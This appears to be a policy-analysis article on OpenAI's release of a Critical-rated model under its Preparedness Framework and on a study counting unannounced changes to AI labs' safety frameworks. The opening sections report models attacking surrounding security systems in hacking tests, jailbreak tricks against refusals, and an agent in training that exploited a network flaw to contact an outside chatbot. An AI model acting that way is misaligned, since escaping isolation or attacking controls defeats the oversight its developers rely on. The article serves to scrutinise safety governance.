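OpenAI had no new standard to apply, so it used the general one. On September 1, it wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. In the system card, OpenAI described stronger protections against misuse and misbehaviour, including stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model during development.

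Its evidence before the release included these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden cyber requests that use known tricks to defeat its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks the surrounding security systems when given a very hard hacking task | 56% of tests | No attempts |

OpenAI built the second test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July breach, and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. The improvement is large and directly relevant to what went wrong. But the test covers one known failure, and a model that passes it might still misbehave in a situation OpenAI hasn't thought to simulate.

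The first result, that Astra did not refuse about one in twelve of the requests, shows why the missing standard matters. OpenAI has other defences besides the model's refusals, such as automated filters and investigations of suspicious accounts, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Together these measures may well be enough, but version 2 gives no figure or description to compare them with, and it uses the same phrase for Critical models as for High ones. Zach Stein-Perlman criticised that phrase as too vague in 2025, and OpenAI has now relied on it to release a Critical model.

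### New rules outside the framework

OpenAI kept publishing new rules during the autumn, but it did so in blog posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star" and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Codifying them would go well beyond version 2, under which most reports come only before deployment.

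Six weeks later, OpenAI had still not published a new Preparedness Framework. Its *Safety* news page for October 7 to November 9 lists posts on a revised Model Spec, several system cards and a system for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework.

The fullest statement of the new approach is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. It describes what the company does at each of three stages:

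- **Research:** OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors everything they produce.
- **Internal deployment:** Employees use a model for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI tests the model's alignment first and keeps monitoring all its output.
- **External deployment:** OpenAI adds more safety tests, outside testing for its most capable models, and investigations of suspicious users after release.

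According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. This is much closer to the response the July breach required than anything in version 2. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI explicitly concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

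However, a description of practice is easier to change than a framework. OpenAI can edit a post, or stop doing what the post describes, without publishing a new version number or a changelog. In version 2, the company promises to investigate violations of "this policy", a phrase that does not obviously cover rules it has published elsewhere.

On September 20, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, it had set a target of 30 minutes for its most serious alerts. This alert may have belonged to a lower class, or staff may have missed the target. If the target had been part of the framework, OpenAI would have had to treat missing it as possible noncompliance.

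OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, until October 1, and added two independent barriers. It later introduced a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. No clause in version 2 clearly required the pause, since the company had already specified its safeguards for Astra.

### What the announced reasons predict

OpenAI gave its reasons for the rewrite before publishing the new text, so readers can write down what changes they expect before they see the edits. Usually, readers get a revised policy and its explanation together and have to judge afterwards whether the two match.

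| Reason or aim OpenAI has given | Edit it predicts | Edit it would not explain |
|---|---|---|
| The July breach | Isolation and monitoring rules for training and testing, beginning at the High level | A higher threshold for Critical |
| Astra's Critical rating | A written standard for the safeguards that end a halt | Removal of the halt |
| Safety documents before training continues | A report and a decision before each large training run | Fewer reports before release |
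| More involvement of external organisations | A firm promise of outside testing for the most dangerous models | Outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, as now |

Under the November document, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage but doesn't have to. Version 2 requires the group to judge whether a dangerous model's safeguards are sufficient before release. If OpenAI copied the looser wording into the new framework's rules on release, it would weaken that requirement, and nothing the company has said about the breach or about Astra would explain why.

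In contrast to its earlier argument, the company has since proposed, in a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, that all leading developers agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. It argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org. The proposal does not specify the exact thresholds.

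Anthropic used the same argument in February to make its own promise to pause depend on what competitors do. If OpenAI now made its halt on Critical models conditional in the same way, the reasons it gave in August would not explain the change, because neither the breach nor Astra's abilities involved competitors. The change would be expected from the argument about losing ground. Even then, readers could ask why the existing marginal-risk clause was not enough, since it already lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a competitor has acted.

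## September 2026: a count of unannounced changes across twelve revisions

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all changed clauses in their frameworks without mentioning it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often this happens and published the first results in *Silent Revision* in September 2026. Zhu then recoded much of the data and published new results on November 3 that differ from the first in important ways.

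The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, was already logging changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones, in its AI Policy Watchtower. The log documents individual edits, but calculating a rate also requires fixed rules for what counts as a change and what counts as announcing it. Stelling and colleagues had compared old and new texts for two developers but had not turned the comparison into a measure.

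### What Zhu counted

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that METR lists. Seven developers have published at least two labelled versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Together they have made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced the individual commitments in 12 of them.

The resulting sheet has 710 records, one for each commitment found in the older text, the newer text or both. Each record contains the wording from the two versions. For a material change, it also contains the passage in the developer's account that covers the change, or a note that no such passage exists. Of the 480 material changes, 306 altered or removed an old commitment and 174 added a new one.

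xAI published no account of its four revisions. Its 88 material changes can therefore show whether its framework became stricter or looser, but not how well the company explained itself. That leaves eight revisions, with 392 material changes, for calculating how much developers announce.

The revisions that Zhu left out include the five for which Anthropic published a redline. A redline marks every edit, so Zhu counts the rate of unannounced changes in these revisions as zero. To check this, Zhu traced one of them in full, from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy to version 3.1. It contained 61 commitments and five material changes, and the redline marked all five. The written summaries omitted one of the five and described another only vaguely. The study's main rates describe revisions without a redline, so they overstate how much goes unannounced across all revisions.

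Zhu also considered other ways to decide what to count. Counting every edit would have included changes to punctuation. Scoring both versions against a list of good practices, such as the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used, would have missed changes to commitments that aren't on the list. Counting only changes of verb, such as "will" to "may", would have missed most of the material changes.

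### Two rates

Three edits from 2026 show how Zhu classifies changes. Meta's new release rule counts as announced, and Microsoft's "adjusting" of its review interval counts as partly announced. Meta also deleted a sentence saying it intended to keep releasing models openly. This deletion counts as unannounced because Meta's changelog doesn't mention it.

A partly announced change could reasonably count as a success or a failure, so Zhu calculates two rates. The strict rate treats it as a failure:

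> (partly announced + unannounced) ÷ all material changes = (134 + 118) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 = 64%

The lenient rate counts only the changes that the developer did not mention at all:

> unannounced ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The difference between the two rates, 34 percentage points, is the share of changes that developers mentioned only vaguely. Developers fully announced the remaining 140 changes, or 36%.

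| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Unannounced | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI version 2 (April 2025) | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
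| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta version 2 (April 2026) | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0 (July 2026) | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

Anthropic and Meta made 246 of the 392 changes, so they strongly influence the combined rates. Giving each of the eight revisions equal weight makes little difference, producing a strict rate of 66% and a lenient rate of 31%.

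Zhu puts the margin of error for the strict rate at 59% to 69%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the 392 changes as independent. The same few people usually write the whole account of a revision, and if they are vague about one clause, they will probably be vague about others. It would be more accurate to treat the study as eight observations, which range from 48% to 86%.

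How fully developers announce a change also seems to depend on its subject. They did not fully announce 78% of the changes to governance, such as who approves a decision or receives a report, compared with 46% of the changes to which risks they test for. Changes to thresholds and testing triggers had a strict rate of 60% but a lenient rate of only 18%, so when developers didn't fully announce one of these changes, they usually mentioned it without making clear what had changed. Zhu didn't test whether the differences between subjects could be due to chance, and some of the groups are small.

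### Narrative posts, itemised lists and length

Developers who published itemised lists did not fully announce 61% of their changes (153 of 250), compared with 70% (99 of 142) for those who wrote narrative accounts.

That difference could easily be chance. Only three of the eight accounts are narratives. Zhu recalculated the difference for each of the 56 ways to label three of the eight accounts as narratives, and in 13% of them it was at least as large as the real one. On the lenient count, the two forms are almost the same, at 32% for narratives and 29% for lists. Zhu called the difference "suggestive" in September but now reports it as not established.

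Zhu also compared the strict rate with each account's length and number of separate items. In the September version, the rate correlated weakly with length (−0.17) and more strongly with the number of items (−0.58), meaning that accounts with more items tended to leave fewer changes unclear. Zhu still concludes that the rate falls as the number of items rises, but with only eight cases, a correlation of −0.58 could easily be due to chance.

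The number of items is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a developer describes a revision. OpenAI published 12 items for 42 changes and Microsoft published six for 21, or one item for every 3.5 changes in both cases, yet OpenAI's strict rate was 57% and Microsoft's was 86%. Anthropic published only 11 items for 79 changes in 2024 and did slightly better than OpenAI. Anthropic's items were short paragraphs that often gave both the old and the new rule, while Microsoft's were single lines, so the content of the items seems to matter at least as much as their number.

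### Which changes developers describe clearly

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it out of the framework's binding text. The share varied greatly between revisions. OpenAI's 2025 revision weakened 30 of the 32 commitments it altered, while Google DeepMind's version 3.1 weakened six of 16.

The 75% figure depends partly on counting as weakenings the 54 edits that both loosen and tighten a commitment. Leaving these edits out lowers the share to 70%, and counting them as strengthenings lowers it to 58%.

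The other choice, to leave the 174 new commitments out of the 306 changes, makes more difference, because most of them add to the developer's obligations. If they are included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. So developers usually loosened an old promise when they altered it, but this doesn't show that frameworks as a whole became weaker. The 48% doesn't show that they stayed about as strong either, since a new promise to publish a changelog doesn't make up for a lost promise to stop training.

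Developers also described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. They did not fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions, although some of these comparisons involve very few cases. OpenAI, for example, strengthened only two of its old commitments.

On the lenient count, the gap nearly disappears. Zhu reports an odds ratio of 1.15, meaning the odds that a developer failed to mention a change at all were 15% higher for weakenings than for strengthenings. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four (p = 0.74). On the strict count, the odds were roughly twice as high for weakenings as for strengthenings.

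Developers were about equally likely to leave out changes that made a rule stricter and changes that made one looser. When they did mention a change, they were more likely to describe it plainly if it made a rule stricter, and to use a vague word such as "adjusting" or "sharpened" if it made a rule looser.

How Zhu classifies mixed edits may explain part of this gap. Suppose a developer widens a rule to cover more releases but stops naming the body that enforces it, and announces only the wider coverage. Zhu classes the edit as a weakening, and the edit can't count as fully announced because the developer's account omits the part that became weaker. Some of the apparent vagueness about weakenings could therefore come from accounts that accurately describe half of a mixed edit.

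### Before and after California's law

Three of the eight revisions came before January 1, 2026, when California's duty to justify material changes took effect, and five came after it.

| | Material changes | Not fully announced | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law (3 revisions) | 153 | 92 (60%) | 35 (23%) |
| After the law (5 revisions) | 239 | 160 (67%) | 83 (35%) |

Both rates rose slightly, but this is very weak evidence about the law, because the two groups contain different companies. Microsoft, Meta and Naver appear only in the later group. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, but Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

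There was also little basis to expect an improvement, because a company can meet the duty to give a reason without listing its changes, and that duty may not have applied to Anthropic's voluntary policy.

### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model first coded all 710 records, following a written codebook. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. No other person coded the texts independently.

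That spot-check made the coding look more reliable than it was. Three new runs of the same model then coded every record again without access to the earlier codes, and at least one run differed from the sheet on 249 records. Zhu re-examined these records and compared the results with another blind recoding. Together, these checks changed 125 of the codes for whether a developer had announced a change. Some of the differences were to be expected, because Zhu had introduced the "partly announced" category only after the first pass.

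The recoding cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly by moving changes from "unannounced" to "partly announced". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it counts both categories as failures. Readers of the September version would have concluded that developers fail to mention half of their changes, but the current figure is less than a third. It is somewhat reassuring that Zhu, who designed the codebook and expected to find unannounced changes, published a correction that made the problem look smaller.

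Zhu measures agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For announcement codes, alpha between repeated coding and the final sheet is about 0.85 across all records. But many of those records are easy to code, such as those for unchanged commitments. On the records where a coder has to choose between the three categories, alpha is only 0.60 to 0.71. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends drawing only tentative conclusions from values below 0.80, and treats about 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value.

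Whether a change counts as announced depends heavily on judgment. In September, Zhu cited Anthropic's removal of its promise to delete model weights as an example of a change the company had not identified. In the current version, Zhu counts it as fully announced. Anthropic's post doesn't mention deletion, but it says the company is adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", and Zhu now accepts this as announcing the whole class of weakenings. That seems generous, since a reader of the post would not have learned that this promise was gone.

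Zhu also seems to have applied the test unevenly. Naver previously aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It replaced this schedule with assessments before and after launch. In a press release, Naver said it would now consider a system's setting, purpose and effects separately, instead of relying on "a single performance-based criterion". Zhu codes this as a fully announced weakening, although Naver didn't mention the quarterly schedule in that explanation or indicate that the rule had become looser. Microsoft's word "adjusting" was at least as informative about the change to its review interval, but Zhu codes that change as only partly announced.

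Claude may also have coded the changes in Anthropic's texts, 165 of the 392, more favourably because Anthropic makes it. The recoding provides a rough check. The lenient rate for Anthropic's version 3.0 fell from 59% to 31%, while the combined rate for the other seven revisions fell from 51% to 30%. Anthropic's rate fell slightly more, but not by enough to suggest favouritism. However, the first pass and the three later runs all used Claude models, so they could share a bias that this comparison would not reveal. Coding by people or by another company's model would be a better test.

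### How finely to divide a commitment

The rates also depend on what counts as one commitment. If a developer makes two changes, announcing the first clearly but referring to the second only as "updates to our testing rules", the strict rate is 50%. If the coder instead counts the second clause as three commitments, about who runs the tests, when they happen and who sees the results, then three of four changes are not fully announced, and the rate rises to 75% even though the framework and the account are the same.

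Zhu tested this with the September codes by grouping the changes by document section, which gave 99 units. The strict rate fell from 67% to 49%. When Zhu instead classified each section by the majority of its changes, the rate was 66%. Either figure could be right, depending on whether someone wants to know about a particular promise or only which parts of the document to reread. But a researcher who divided the text differently might not reproduce the figure of "64% of changes".

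The study is also limited because it gives every change the same weight. Dropping a promise to halt development counts as one change, and so does adding a clause under which a company may consult experts. A developer that announced its three most important changes but omitted thirty trivial ones would have a very high rate of unannounced changes.

### A disputed case: Anthropic's 2024 pause clause

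Zhu codes Anthropic's 2024 revision as an unannounced weakening of the company's promise to pause. This record matters more than most because it concerns the best-known promise in any of the frameworks.

The coding compares the old promise with Anthropic's statement in version 2.0 that it "will act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". But that statement only introduces a list of measures. One of them, the promise to pause training until ASL-3 security is in place, is the natural counterpart of the old promise.

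Since Anthropic also announced that it was maintaining its commitment to adequate safeguards, someone could argue that it kept the promise and said so.

The best argument for Zhu's coding is that the new clause covers only ASL-3, and neither the announcement nor the changelog points to that narrowing. Readers told that the commitment was unchanged might even be less likely to look for it. "Weakened" is therefore defensible, but "partly announced" would be as reasonable a code as "unannounced", since the account names the general commitment. Changing this code would leave the strict rate the same and lower the lenient rate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

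Nobody appears to have published a reply to the study yet. Zhu released the documents, the coding sheet and the script that calculates the results, so anyone who disagrees with a code can change it and recalculate the rates.

### Announcing a change and explaining it

Zhu measures whether a developer mentions a change, not whether the stated reason fits it. Meta's new release rule counts as fully announced even though the quoted changelog entry gives no reason for it. The pace of releases explains OpenAI's exemption for distilled and quantised models reasonably well, but the exemption counts as unannounced.

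### Why accounts are incomplete

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's research on NASA's 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Vaughan found that specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from seeing the combined effect of many small departures from its rules, a problem she called structural secrecy. Likewise, the people who write a changelog may know only about the changes they meant to make. This would explain gaps in the changelog, but not why weakenings would be less visible than strengthenings.

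The other explanation is decoupling, an idea associated with the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan and the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson. An organisation may keep a formal structure that satisfies outsiders while its work follows different rules. Such an organisation would publicise what it adds to its policies and say less about what it loosens.

Zhu takes the gap between weakenings and strengthenings as evidence for decoupling. The people who write an announcement may describe the new reports and reviews in most detail because they are proud of having created them, so decoupling doesn't require anyone to have hidden anything deliberately.

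Developers omitted weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, as Vaughan's explanation predicts. Only the vague mentions support decoupling, since they were more common for weakenings, and even there a simpler cause may contribute. A new requirement often has a name, such as "Risk Report", that is easy to list. A loosening is often spread over many clauses and is easiest to summarise with a general phrase such as "less prescriptive". Neither explanation fits the fact that developers also failed to describe about half of their strengthenings fully, unless they were also working in considerable haste.

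### The case for requiring a list

The study's comparison of different kinds of account only modestly supports Zhu's proposal that lawmakers require developers to list each material change and its direction. It did not establish that itemised lists are more complete than narratives, and redlines have no unannounced changes by definition.

The 134 partly announced changes are better evidence. In each case, the developer mentioned the general subject but left out the substance or direction, so stating both would fully disclose the change. The proposed rule would also address the specific point on which weakenings are disclosed less well than strengthenings, because a company would have to write "weaker" when it might otherwise have written "adjusted".

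Under such a rule, Anthropic's version 3.0 would have needed about 86 entries. The list would be long, but the company had to draft and approve each change anyway, and it could still publish a short summary for most readers. A harder problem is that the developer would decide which changes are material, and Zhu's coding shows how often careful readers disagree about what an account makes clear.

Anthropic's record shows why Zhu wants a legal duty. Zhu counts redlines for five of seven revisions, but Anthropic lists nine versions, which makes eight revisions. The three without a redline include versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two that replaced the whole policy, where readers most needed help finding the changes.
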